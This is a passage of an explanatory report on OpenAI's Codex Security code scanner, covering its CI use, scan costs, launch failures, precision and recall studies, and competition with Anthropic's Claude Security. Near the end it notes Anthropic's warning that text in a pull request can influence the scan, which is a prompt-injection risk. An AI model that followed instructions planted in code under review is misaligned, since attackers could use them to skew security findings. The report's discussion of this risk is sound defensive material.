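The invoice company could scan one commit ten times with the same settings, count how often each finding appears, and have engineers check which findings are real. Even if a flaw appears in all ten scans, a standard 95% confidence calculation shows only that its true detection rate is probably above 74%, because a flaw with a 74% rate would still appear in all ten about 5% of the time.

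OpenAI also recommends caution. Before releasing the CLI, it told teams using the plugin in CI to start with advisory comments, adjust the instructions, and review the results before making the scan a required check. It repeated the advice to start with advisory results when it released the CLI, and in early September it still described the failing threshold as optional. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Building security review into your SDLC with Codex Security* offered four principles for adding security reviews to the software development life cycle (SDLC), the whole process from design to maintenance.

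A user who replied to OpenAI's announcement on its forum thought that trust in each finding would matter as much as detection. A team can measure that trust during an advisory period. For a month, the invoice company could post every finding on the pull request without blocking anything, and record which ones its engineers accepted. If they accepted nearly all the critical findings but only half of the high ones, the company could block only on critical findings. It should measure again after changing the model, because the old acceptance rate may no longer apply.

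OpenAI also advises companies to keep their existing scanners. Fixed rules suit a required check because they give the same result on every run. Companies can therefore use rules and regression tests to block merges, and use the AI scan to look for flaws that nobody has described yet. Once engineers have confirmed and fixed one of those flaws, they can add its regression test to the required checks.

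Teams on GitHub can also let OpenAI run the check. As OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains, a developer can request a security review by writing "@codex security review" in a comment, or the team can turn on automatic reviews, which can run when someone opens a pull request or each time the author pushes more commits to it. In September, this service was a research preview for eligible ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu and Pro workspaces.

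Anyone who can see the pull request can also see the findings the service posts there. On a public project, a comment about the invoice flaw could publicly describe a possible attack. That may do little harm while the flaw exists only in the proposed change, but it would be dangerous if the live product already contained the same mistake, as it does in the email route.

### What a scan costs

Users who sign in with ChatGPT draw on their plan's usage allowance, while those with an API key pay for every token the model reads or produces, including instructions, source code and reasoning. A scan uses far more input than one would expect from the size of the code, because each request for another file usually means sending the model the earlier conversation again. Providers charge less for this repeated text, known as cached input.

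Here is an illustration with invented prices of $4 per million new input tokens, $0.40 per million cached ones and $20 per million output tokens:

| Part of the scan | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 300,000 | $1.20 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | $0.80 |
| Output, including reasoning | 60,000 | $1.20 |
| Total | 2,360,000 | $3.20 |

Cached input makes up about 85% of the tokens here but only a quarter of the cost. More than a third of the cost comes from output, which is less than 3% of the tokens, so reasoning effort can greatly affect the bill.

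As of August 2026, the CLI used GPT-5.6 Sol by default, with "extra-high" effort, the second-highest of six settings. Users could choose another model, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, or reduce the effort. A team might use cheaper settings for routine changes and keep the defaults for code that handles logins, payments or customers' files. Cheaper settings could miss more flaws, so the team should first try both on code with known flaws. It should also use the same settings for any two scans it wants to compare. Otherwise, it won't know whether a finding disappeared because the code was fixed or because the settings changed.

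The max-cost option stops a scan when its estimated cost passes a limit. OpenAI's example sets the limit at $5, and Vaughan and Trilogy AI chose the same figure for their pull-request commands. In September, OpenAI warned users to treat the limit as an estimate, not a hard cap on spending.

A scan's final bill can exceed the user's cost limit. The CLI checks its running cost estimate against the limit, but requests already in progress can finish after the total has passed it. By default, a main agent and up to eight helpers can work at once. If the limit were $5 and each of the nine had an unfinished $0.20 request when the total reached it, the scan would end at about $6.80. The estimate also uses standard token prices and leaves out fees and surcharges. Matching the results with earlier findings can add another model call, even when the user has set a limit.

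For scans of many repositories, the cost limit applies to each attempt at each repository. One of OpenAI's examples allows three attempts at $25 each, so a repository that uses all three could cost about $75. Running the same command on 40 repositories could cost around $3,000.

The monthly cost of checking pull requests depends heavily on when the scans run. Suppose the invoice company has ten programmers who each open 12 pull requests a month, 120 in all. In OpenAI's sample workflow for the plugin, the review runs when someone opens a pull request and again after each later push. If the programmers push two more times per pull request on average, the company pays for 360 scans a month.

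| Average cost per scan | One scan per pull request (120) | A scan after every push (360) | Three scans after every push (1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $240 | $720 | $2,160 |
| $5 | $600 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| $13 | $1,560 | $4,680 | $14,040 |

The $2 row is an assumption, and the $5 row assumes every scan reaches the example limit. The $13 row uses the cost of a failed run from launch week. That user seems to have been scanning a whole repository, so a small diff scan should usually cost less. The company can cut the bill by two-thirds by scanning only when a pull request is ready for review, but it would need to scan again if the author changes the code afterwards.

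Investigating false alarms may cost as much as the tokens. If 10% of the 120 pull requests set off a false alarm, and each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, engineers spend six hours a month on them. At $100 an hour, that is $600, the same as 120 scans at $5 each.

A low limit can also waste money. A scan that stops at a $5 limit with exit code 2 still costs $5 but doesn't clear the change. If a quarter of the 120 scans ended this way, the company would spend $150 on unfinished scans and still have to check those 30 pull requests again, at a higher limit or by hand.

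### Failures in launch week and later fixes

One early user reported on Hacker News that a scan of a small repository ran for 52 minutes and 47 seconds and used half of their weekly allowance on ChatGPT's Pro plan, but the result was lost because HEAD had changed. HEAD is Git's name for the commit a user currently has checked out, and it changes when the user makes a new commit or switches to another branch. Another reader gave the plan's price as $100 or $200 a month, which would make half a week's allowance worth roughly $12 or $23.

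Rejecting the result was reasonable because, if the code changes during a scan, some findings may describe the old version and others the new one, so the report can't accurately name a single commit. But the CLI could have avoided the problem by scanning a private copy, or at least by detecting the change and stopping early. The fault is less likely to affect CI, where the job has its own copy of the code that nobody is editing. Programmers can get the same protection on their own machines by scanning a separate copy.

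Another user's scan hit the account's per-minute token limit, and the CLI stopped after retrying for about a minute. The user couldn't resume from the partial output it had saved, and the failed run had cost about $13. Michael, the OpenAI team member answering questions on Hacker News, agreed that a per-minute limit shouldn't end a scan so quickly and said the CLI still needed "proper retries and resume".

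A third user set a $100 cost limit, and the scan reached it before finishing. The user couldn't tell whether a complete scan would have cost $105 or $500. A company also lost about $100 when the model's safeguards ended its scan. A cost limit can contain such losses, but as Michael admitted about the 52-minute scan, it doesn't fix the underlying fault or restore the user's allowance.

Several people also complained that they couldn't tell what the program was doing. For most of a scan, their screens showed only "Running scan", and one user thought it had frozen. OpenAI told users in the plugin documentation not to stop a scan just because one phase was taking longer than another, but this advice was hard to follow in the CLI, which didn't show the phases.

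OpenAI fixed some of these faults within weeks:

| Fault in launch week | Later state |
|---|---|
| No useful progress display | By mid-August, the CLI showed the current phase, then the time, estimated cost and available token counts at the end |
| A rate limit ended the scan after a minute | By mid-August, OpenAI described rate limits and network failures as retryable |
| An interrupted scan had to start again | By September, deep scans in the desktop app and scans of many repositories could resume |
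| Reaching the cost limit wasted the whole scan | By mid-August, a deep scan that had finished its search returned its completed findings and a list of unconfirmed ones |
| A change of HEAD ruined the scan | OpenAI's August manual and September article mention no fix |

Most of the improvements to recovery therefore helped large scans. For a standard scan of one repository, the August manual described a rerun command that repeats the scan on the current code. A pull-request check that fails near the end may have to start over, in which case the team pays for both attempts.

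## How well it finds real vulnerabilities

Security teams judge a scanner by its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. Suppose the invoice company's code contains ten flaws, and a scan reports eight findings, six of them real. The scan's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The company can measure precision by checking every finding, but it can measure recall only on code whose flaws it already knows. OpenAI published many figures about Codex Security between March and June 2026, but none of them was for precision or recall.

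### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI published its first results with the research preview in March. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added a count of fixes in April, and its *Daybreak* (2026) reported larger totals in June.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 792 critical and 10,561 high findings in 1.2 million commits | Reports from 30 days of scanning beta customers' code | How many were real |
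| March | False positives down by more than 50% | The change during the beta, across all repositories | The rate at the start |
| March | Noise down 84% | The best result OpenAI mentioned, "in one case" | The typical result |
| April | Over 3,000 critical and high flaws fixed | Fixes that Codex Security "contributed to" | How many such flaws it had reported |
| June | 30 million commits in 30,000 codebases | The amount of code history scanned | The number of findings |
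| June | 70,000 findings marked fixed by people, and 500,000 judged fixed automatically | Findings that OpenAI considers closed | The number still open or dismissed |

If every finding in March came from a different commit, about 0.07% of commits had a critical finding and 0.9% had a high-severity one. The low critical rate shows that critical alarms are rare, but a scanner that flagged 792 commits at random would have the same rate. OpenAI presented the rate as a sign that the scanner spares reviewers from noise, but judging that would require knowing how many of the 11,353 findings somebody checked and how many of those were real.

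OpenAI's percentage improvements are hard to interpret because it didn't give the starting rates. A false-positive rate that halves might fall from 80% of findings to 40%, or from 10% to 5%, and a team could tolerate 5% far more easily than 40%. The same problem applies to OpenAI's report that findings with exaggerated severity had become over 90% less common.

The April figure of 3,000 fixes covers both critical and high-severity flaws. It equals about a quarter of the critical and high-severity findings from the 30-day sample in March, but the comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and perhaps different customers. Customers may have rejected the remaining findings as false or not got to them yet.

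In June, the stronger evidence was the 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed, a little over two per codebase, because somebody had looked at each one and closed it. OpenAI didn't explain how the service automatically classified another 500,000 as fixed. If it relied on later scans, some of those flaws may still be there, since a scan can miss a flaw that an earlier one found. The total number of findings would also help, because 570,000 fixes would be nearly all of 600,000 findings but fewer than one in ten of six million.

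According to OpenAI, its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model scored 85.6% in June on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Reproducing flaws is useful for validation, but the score doesn't measure how many unknown flaws a Codex Security scan would find.

### Flaws that maintainers confirmed

Several software projects have confirmed and fixed flaws that OpenAI reported. OpenAI said in March that 14 of its discoveries had received CVE numbers, "with dual reporting on two", and listed examples.

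One is in Gogs, a program for hosting Git repositories on one's own server. Gogs offers two-factor login, which requires a code as well as a password, and gives users recovery codes in case they lose the device that produces the usual ones. According to MITRE's public catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-64175*, Gogs didn't check whose recovery code it was accepting, so an attacker who had stolen a password could log in to the victim's account with a recovery code from the attacker's own account. As with the invoice flaw, the program never checked ownership.

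GitHub's *GHSA-p6x6-9mx6-26wj* (2026) rates the Gogs flaw as high severity and reproduces OpenAI's report, dated 5 August 2025. GitHub reviewed the entry on 6 February 2026. The flaw had been in Gogs since version 0.11.19, and the developers fixed it in version 0.13.4.

Three more are in GnuTLS, a library that programs use for encrypted connections. Its developers fixed all three in July 2025, before OpenAI had announced Aardvark. Coopersmith (2025), in *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs*, reproduces their descriptions:

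| Flaw | What could go wrong | Whom GnuTLS credits | GnuTLS's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32990 | The certificate tool writes past the end of a block of memory when a settings file has too many entries | David Aitel | Low |
| CVE-2025-32988 | The library frees the same memory twice after an error in exporting a certificate | OpenAI's security research team | Low |
| CVE-2025-32989 | The library reads past the end of a block of memory when a certificate contains a false length | OpenAI's team, for the report; the fuzzer oss-fuzz also spotted it | Medium |

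NVD's *CVE-2025-32990* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the certificate tool's flaw as an off-by-one error, meaning the program goes one place too far. An attacker would have to get someone to run the tool on a malicious settings file, which probably explains the low rating. OpenAI included all three flaws among its "high impact" examples and listed GnuTLS among the projects where it had reported "critical vulnerabilities". The maintainers agreed that the flaws were real but rated none above medium.

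In January 2026, OpenAI reported that a specially made encrypted email could overflow a block of memory in GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. GnuPG's *gpg-agent stack buffer overflow in pkdecrypt using KEM* (2026) shows that the developers closed the report as resolved.

OpenAI's list has 16 CVE numbers rather than 14, probably because of two flaws in OpenSSL, another encryption library. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits CVE-2025-11187 to two researchers at Aisle and one at Metadust. OpenSSL (2026) credits CVE-2025-15467 to Stanislav Fort of Aisle, who reported it in December 2025. These are presumably the two cases of dual reporting, in which OpenAI found a flaw that others also reported.

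The confirmed flaws show that OpenAI's tool can find real and sometimes subtle mistakes in mature software. We can't tell how often it succeeds, because OpenAI hasn't said how many projects it scanned or how many of its reports maintainers rejected. It is also unclear how much the scanner did without expert help, because the credits go to people or to OpenAI's research team.

The same problem affects some of OpenAI's most impressive results. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's staff used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox during a safety evaluation. Mozilla fixed it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, and OpenAI says the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If so, those teams thought the flaw valuable enough to build an attack on. But OpenAI's staff found it with a general model, and an ordinary customer's scan might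 have missed it.

### A comparison with no published method

*Codex Security CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports the most favorable comparison with other scanners and describes it as independent testing on a single codebase.

| Scanner | Findings | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Security | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| Snyk | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Semgrep | 147 | 29 | 20% |

On these figures, Codex Security would waste much less of a team's time, with eight unconfirmed findings to Semgrep's 118. But Semgrep found six more real flaws, so a team with time to investigate the unconfirmed findings might prefer it.

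Vaughan took the figures from a review by the site Agent Finder and doesn't identify the codebase, the scanner versions or the people who confirmed the findings. The review is also the source for a price per thousand lines of code, although OpenAI charges API users by the token. Nobody can repeat or check a test described in so little detail, so the table illustrates the trade-off between precision and recall but isn't evidence about the products.

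### A test on code changes

Researchers at the University of Illinois published a much better documented test in October 2026 (Yang, Yang and colleagues, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*). They collected 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of them, they confirmed that the change had introduced the vulnerability by running the same attack on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before the change, work after it, and fail again after the developers' later fix.

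Each AI agent received the change, its commit message and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. It earned credit only if it explained the cause correctly. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested, but a second judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports that contained findings.

The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol both in ordinary Codex and inside the Codex Security plugin, with the same reasoning effort:

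| | Ordinary Codex | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly explained | 148 (55.8%) | 126 (47.5%) |
| Reports that missed the flaw | 76 | 67 |
| Empty reports | 41 | 72 |
| Average cost per change | $0.74 | $3.74 |
| Average time per change | 2.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

OpenAI's specialised workflow, Codex Security, found fewer flaws than its general coding agent, Codex, and cost about five times as much. The average cost per flaw found was about $7.90 for Codex Security and $1.30 for Codex.

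Codex Security explained fewer of the known flaws mainly because it more often reported nothing. It seems to have left out right and wrong reports in about the same proportion. Among reports with at least one finding, 65% explained the known flaw with Codex Security (126 of 193) and 66% without it (148 of 224). These percentages don't measure precision, because every change in the test contained a known flaw, and a report could also describe other real ones. In everyday use most changes are harmless, and a scanner that reports less might raise far fewer false alarms on them, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure that.

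They also ran Codex Security as a static scan, in which the model doesn't try to reproduce a flaw by running the program. Running the program might confirm a real flaw that the model would otherwise drop for lack of proof, but it wouldn't help with a flaw the model had never detected. Each agent reviewed each change only once.

A specialised workflow can raise recall. Anthropic's published equivalent, the Defending Code reference harness, increased Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points, but it cost about ten times the typical cost of a direct review and produced more findings for people to read.

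Using a newer model made more difference than changing the workflow. In ordinary Codex, GPT-6 Sol found 202 of the 265 flaws, 54 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The best agent, Grok 4.6, found 207, and the eight models together missed 23. The study didn't test Codex Security with GPT-6 Sol, so its results may understate what users could achieve by late 2026.

When the agents missed a flaw in direct reviews, 68% of the time they reported a problem in a file that contained it but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a reference to memory that the program could already have released. All eight models flagged the file, but four said the program never released the memory. A developer who believed them might add a second release and create a new flaw.

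The agents also found only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. An AI scanner should have its greatest advantage over fixed rules in finding logic errors, but logic errors in a browser's JavaScript engine may be much harder to recognise than a missing ownership check on an invoice page.

### A test on whole applications

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of full-repository scans on 20 open-source web applications containing 108 flaws that an outside attacker could reach. All five researchers work for Snyk, whose rule-based scanner, Snyk Code, competes with Codex Security. Some of the applications were deliberately vulnerable teaching programs, and the researchers planted other flaws with the help of AI models. They wrote and checked a working attack for each flaw.

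For most flaws, a finding counted as correct only if it gave the right type of flaw and the lines where the attacker's input enters and where it reaches a dangerous operation, each within two lines of the actual location.

| Tool | Flaws matched, of 108 | Findings reported | Share of findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code's security review, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
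| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 15.8% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 12.7% |

The location rule accounts for much of Codex Security's poor result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have received credit for 80 of the 108 flaws if it only had to locate them in the right file. In one application, an attacker could run commands on the server through a function that creates PDFs. Codex Security reported the first line of the function, six lines above the dangerous command, so it received no credit.

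Tal and colleagues argue that developers need the exact line to act. They may in a long function, but most programmers would spot a dangerous command six lines further down. The strict rule suits a tool like Snyk Code, which traces input to an exact operation. With a tolerance of ten lines, Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol would have matched 71 flaws, while Snyk Code would have gained none. That is still fewer than the 89 flaws Snyk Code matched under the strict rule.

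The table's last column gives only a minimum for precision, because a finding that matched nothing on the list could still be real. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched findings were of types the test didn't cover, such as passwords written into the code. Some of Codex Security's unmatched findings were correct except for the line number.

The researchers examined the unmatched findings that several tools had reported and Snyk Code hadn't. They confirmed seven real vulnerabilities missing from their own list and reproduced them all in the running applications. Codex Security had reported all seven, counting its three models together, and Claude Code had reported six. The selection favoured Codex Security somewhat, since it had three chances to help a finding qualify, but the researchers work for a competitor and still confirmed that it had found real flaws their own product missed.

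On this test, Codex Security matched 11 fewer flaws under the strict rule with GPT-5.6 Sol, the CLI's default in August, than with GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Sol cost 35 times as much. Each model scanned each application only once, so the ranking could change if the scans were repeated.

Snyk Code finished scanning all 20 applications in eight minutes, while each of the comparable AI setups took at least 2.4 hours. But it found none of the three flaws that let users access or change data without permission, a category that includes the invoice flaw. Claude Code found two or three of them, depending on the model and settings. Together, Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 found 101 of the 108 flaws. These results support OpenAI's advice to keep existing scanners.

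Both studies therefore give reason to doubt that Codex Security's workflow is the most effective way to use OpenAI's models, at least for recall. Neither tested the cloud service, which produced OpenAI's own totals.

### From found flaws to fixed ones

AI agents are less reliable when they have to fix a vulnerability as well as find it. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on 250 tasks in real repositories, where they had to find a flaw without being given a diagnosis and then fix it. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of first attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

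*SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 similar tasks, and no agent passed more than 30% of its runs under strict scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, at 25% or 26% depending on the software that controlled it. The agents often made partial repairs, which raised their average scores but didn't count as passes. The large gap between the two benchmarks' results probably reflects different tasks and scoring rules as much as different models. Neither benchmark tested Codex Security's repair workflow, whose separate reviewer might catch some incomplete patches.

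Human effort limits the number of fixes too. In June, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects repair flaws as well as find them. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the programme's main web page, gave these totals as of October 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 |
| Issues identified | 858 |
| Patches produced | 263 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 |

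If each patch fixed one issue, maintainers had accepted fixes for about 17% of the issues. Some of the others were probably false alarms or duplicates, because OpenAI counted issues before anyone had finished validating them. Others may still have been waiting for a patch or a review. Even so, the setting was favourable, because paid security engineers checked the findings and wrote the patches.

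Maintainers had complained of too many poor reports before the March launch, and by June OpenAI was writing that they had to sift through thousands. It cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. If one of those developers received 20 reports a month and spent two hours on each, the reports would take up a full working week each month, even if all of them were false.

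In its account of Patch the Planet, OpenAI acknowledged that the strongest models, including its own, still produce "a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits engineers therefore reviewed every issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, reproducing the evidence, removing duplicates and correcting the severity. Codex Security is supposed to do much of this automatically, so the manual review suggests that OpenAI didn't consider automatic validation sufficient for reports to outsiders.

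*MobileCybench* (2026) also found that AI agents report flaws faster than maintainers can review them, and it proposes a way to reduce that load. Its 495 probes, written for 13 Android apps, each check whether an attack has broken a particular security rule. A computer replays the reported attack and runs the probes, so a reviewer can see whether the attack worked and which rule it broke. The project uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and maintainers have confirmed most of them.

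For the invoice service, a probe could check whether the bakery has received a file that belongs to the garage. It would catch the flaws in both the download page and the email route, even if the person who wrote the probe hadn't thought of either. But the researchers needed an average of 38 probes per app, and the volunteers on a one- or two-person project may struggle to find time to write them.

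## Claude Security and the contest for the application security market

Snyk and Semgrep belong to an established business, application security, whose firms sell tools for finding and fixing flaws in a company's own software. The Next Web called OpenAI's release of the CLI a "land grab" in this market. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Codex passed five million weekly users in June 2026, and the CLI brings security scanning to the terminals and automatic checks where those people already work.
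2. The CLI is free, but a scan calls a model that OpenAI charges for.
3. The money for those scans comes out of budgets that now go to Snyk, Semgrep and Veracode, which all sell scanners, and to GitHub, which has repair features of its own.
4. OpenAI also gets ahead of Anthropic, whose Claude Security does much the same job.

The first two steps described the product accurately in July. The third is a forecast, and The Next Web named no customer who had moved spending between suppliers. The fourth is a guess about motive. The Next Web called the release a "direct shot" at Anthropic, but OpenAI had announced Aardvark nearly four months before Anthropic released any such scanner, and had created the CLI's repository nine days before Anthropic released a rival plugin. OpenAI may have timed the release with Anthropic in mind, but it was already building the tool.

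The second step became weaker in August, when OpenAI added support for other providers. A company can now run OpenAI's free client on a Claude model through OpenRouter and pay OpenAI nothing. The manual includes instructions for doing this, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't want the CLI only as a way to sell its own models. OpenAI may hope that its workflow and report format become standard, and that most users will keep the default model.

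### From Claude Code Security to Claude Security

Anthropic released its scanner on 20 February 2026 as Claude Code Security, a limited preview for customers on its Enterprise and Team plans. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for free, faster access and reported that its own team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

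On 30 April, Anthropic shortened the name to Claude Security and opened a public beta to all Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) promised that Team and Max customers would get access soon. In December the hosted service was still open only to Enterprise customers, although Team customers had been eligible for the February preview.

Anthropic then added a version that runs on the programmer's own machine, as OpenAI had. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Security Plugin* (2026) dates this plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 22 July, six days before OpenAI published the CLI. In early December, Smith's *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (2026) covered the plugin's arrival in GitHub Actions, where OpenAI's CLI could already run.

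### How Claude Security scans and repairs code

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Security* describes the hosted service as it stood in early December. A team creates a project and connects up to eight repositories. Claude reads the code, writes a threat model that the team can edit, and runs a deep first scan. It then checks new commits without a fixed schedule, deciding how much to read based on the risk and complexity of the changes.

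This could settle whether a gateway blocks the bakery's request in the invoice flaw, if the team adds the repository that configures the gateway, even if only as context.

Claude rechecks each finding before reporting it. In February, Anthropic described this step as Claude trying to prove or disprove its own results. OpenAI's validation, as described, goes further by running the program, where practical, to try to reproduce the flaw.

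To repair a flaw, a user clicks "Fix", which opens a Claude Code session for that one vulnerability. A person has to review and approve the patch. When the code later changes, Claude rechecks the finding and marks it fixed if the repair works.

Anthropic seems to have changed how Claude Security handles flaws that reappear. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that the service reopens the old finding. By December, Anthropic was telling users that a returning flaw normally appears as a new finding, while the old one stays marked as fixed. A team that counts new findings each month would therefore count some old flaws twice.

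Dismissed findings carry a more serious risk. If a later scan reports an issue that the team has already dismissed, Claude keeps it closed. If a developer dismisses a false alarm about the invoice page and a colleague later removes the ownership check, Claude may mistake the real flaw for the old false alarm. OpenAI's scanner is supposed to check whether the reason for a dismissal still holds in the current code, which is safer if it works.

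The two companies also rate severity differently. Anthropic reserves "critical" for flaws that anyone can exploit over the network without logging in, and that let the attacker read and change data. The bakery has to log in and can only read the garage's invoices, so the invoice flaw rates high at most on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI's July rules allowed a critical rating for the same flaw because it exposes one customer's data to another. A team that responds urgently only to critical findings could therefore fix the flaw immediately if OpenAI's scanner reported it, but wait if Anthropic's did.

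### Access, price and public code

Anthropic handles the risk that a scanner could help attackers differently from OpenAI. Since 21 August, hosted scans have run on its Mythos models, its strongest for security work, which it otherwise gives only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer a model towards harmful work. Claude Security customers receive findings and suggested patches but can't give Mythos their own instructions, so they don't need to join Anthropic's vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

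This arrangement should spare owners some of the refusals that Codex Security users met, since Anthropic controls the task and doesn't have to guess the intent behind each request. The danger remains, because an accurate report on the invoice flaw also shows how to steal invoices. Anthropic therefore forbids customers to scan code they don't own, except open-source components inside their own software, so a consultancy can't use the hosted service on a client's code.

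Customers pay for the tokens they use, with no platform fee, but they need an Enterprise plan and a seat that includes Claude Code for each user. When Anthropic relaunched the service on 21 October, it offered eligible organisations up to $25,000 in credits a month for two months, ending by 31 December. At the earlier example price of $5 a scan, the invoice company's 360 monthly scans would cost $1,800, so $25,000 would cover almost 14 months of scans. Claude's scans may cost more or less, and a firm with ten programmers may not want an Enterprise plan.

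Anthropic retired the earlier version on 23 November and moved most existing projects to the new one. Projects with a scan schedule normally began continuous monitoring automatically within a day or two. Once their credits run out, these customers will pay for monitoring unless they pause it, so Anthropic's offer looks at least as much like an attempt to gain market share quickly as OpenAI's free client does.

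The hosted service doesn't support Zero Data Retention, in which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's data after processing it, so it doesn't suit every company's data rules. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) advises European teams to decide which repositories they may connect before they turn the service on. It adds that a company with its own Git server has to let Anthropic reach that server from the internet.

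Anthropic recommends the plugin to customers who need Zero Data Retention or want to use another provider. According to Anthropic's documentation from early December, the plugin requires a paid plan, an API account, or access through a provider such as Amazon Bedrock. It uses the models already available to the account, so it doesn't give access to Mythos.

If the safeguards flag a request on a Fable model, Claude Code reruns it on an Opus model, and the scan should then finish. If the safeguards stop one of the scan's agents, the user has to start again, much as some early users of the Codex CLI did. On other providers' services, a flagged request may end in a refusal.

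The plugin's patching resembles OpenAI's. One agent drafts the patch in a scratch copy of the repository, and another reviews it and runs the project's tests where it can. If the reviewer can't confirm that the patch fixes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves other behaviour unchanged, the user gets an explanation instead of a patch.

In GitHub Actions, the plugin can post a review and block a merge. Anthropic warns teams to use it only in repositories where they trust everyone who can push changes, because text in a pull request can influence the scan. By default, the job fails for pull requests from outsiders' forks, so open-source projects have the same difficulty as with the Codex CLI.

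Anthropic also publishes some of its code. *Claude Security*, the plugin's page in Anthropic's directory, links to the source code, and Cyber Security News (2026) describes a separate public repository, claude-code-security-review, as a reference example of agents that find and patch flaws. As with OpenAI, users can read the workflow but not download the models. The Next Web's phrase "gated engine" would fit Anthropic's hosted scanner equally well.

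### The two products side by side

| | Claude Security | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| First outside users | 20 February 2026, as Claude Code Security | 30 October 2025, as Aardvark |
| Wider release of the hosted service | Public beta, 30 April 2026 | Research preview, 6 March 2026 |
| Tools for the user's own machine | Plugin, 22 July 2026 | Plugin by June 2026; CLI and SDK, 28 July 2026 |
| Plans that include the hosted service | Enterprise (December 2026) | Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro (November 2026) |
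| What local scans need | Paid plan, API account or another provider (December 2026) | ChatGPT login, API key or another provider (August 2026) |
| Model | Mythos in the hosted service; the account's own models in the plugin (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol by default in the CLI, with others available (August 2026) |
| Price | Hosted: tokens, plus the Enterprise plan (December 2026) | CLI: plan allowance or tokens (August 2026) |
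| Public code | Plugin and a reference example (2026) | CLI, SDK and plugin, under Apache 2.0 (July 2026) |
| Continuous scanning | Since 21 October 2026 | Commit scanning since Aardvark; expanded 30 September 2026 |

The products have grown more alike, and each company has sometimes added a feature within months of the other. They now differ most clearly in who can use the strongest models. A large company with an Enterprise plan can get a Mythos scan from Anthropic without vetting. OpenAI opens its hosted service to more kinds of customer, but reserves its specialised security models for organisations it has approved.

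OpenAI has also begun renaming its products. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented two more tools on 12 November: Daybreak Red Team, which automates penetration tests, and Daybreak Defense Factory, which speeds up the preparation of patches. In late November, OpenAI's product page used the name Defense Factory for remote scanning and patching, and called the plugin the Daybreak Plugin. The CLI and SDK kept the Codex Security name.

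### How established vendors responded

*AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes sharp falls in cybersecurity shares when Anthropic announced Claude Code Security in February. JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software components, was among the companies whose shares dropped that day. The product was then a limited preview, so investors reacted before most customers could have. The falls show what investors feared, but they are weak evidence of whether JFrog would lose customers.

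Semgrep has added AI to its rules. Semgrep (2026) sells what it calls an agentic platform, which gives AI agents the tools and context to find and fix flaws. It has also launched Guardian, which scans AI-generated code as soon as an agent writes it, with the first 30 days free.

In September, Semgrep was also advertising a programme to help customers switch from Checkmarx or Snyk, two other established vendors. It may have targeted them because their customers have contracts and budgets that it can win. If most of the customers Semgrep was losing were already going to OpenAI and Anthropic, one would expect it to target those companies instead.

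Snyk's researchers responded with their accuracy test on whole applications, in which Snyk's scanner did better overall but not on authorisation flaws. Snyk was defending its product by publishing the test, but the authorisation results also gave customers a reason to buy an AI scanner alongside it.

Endor Labs has partnered with OpenAI, although it sells code scanning and would seem to be a direct competitor. It has connected its product to OpenAI's Defense Factory to help customers find, sort and fix vulnerabilities there.

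Security vendors don't seem to have responded by cutting prices. Semgrep's free month is a trial, and the largest discounts have come from the AI companies. Those discounts would fit an attempt by OpenAI and Anthropic to win the market, but software companies also usually discount new products.

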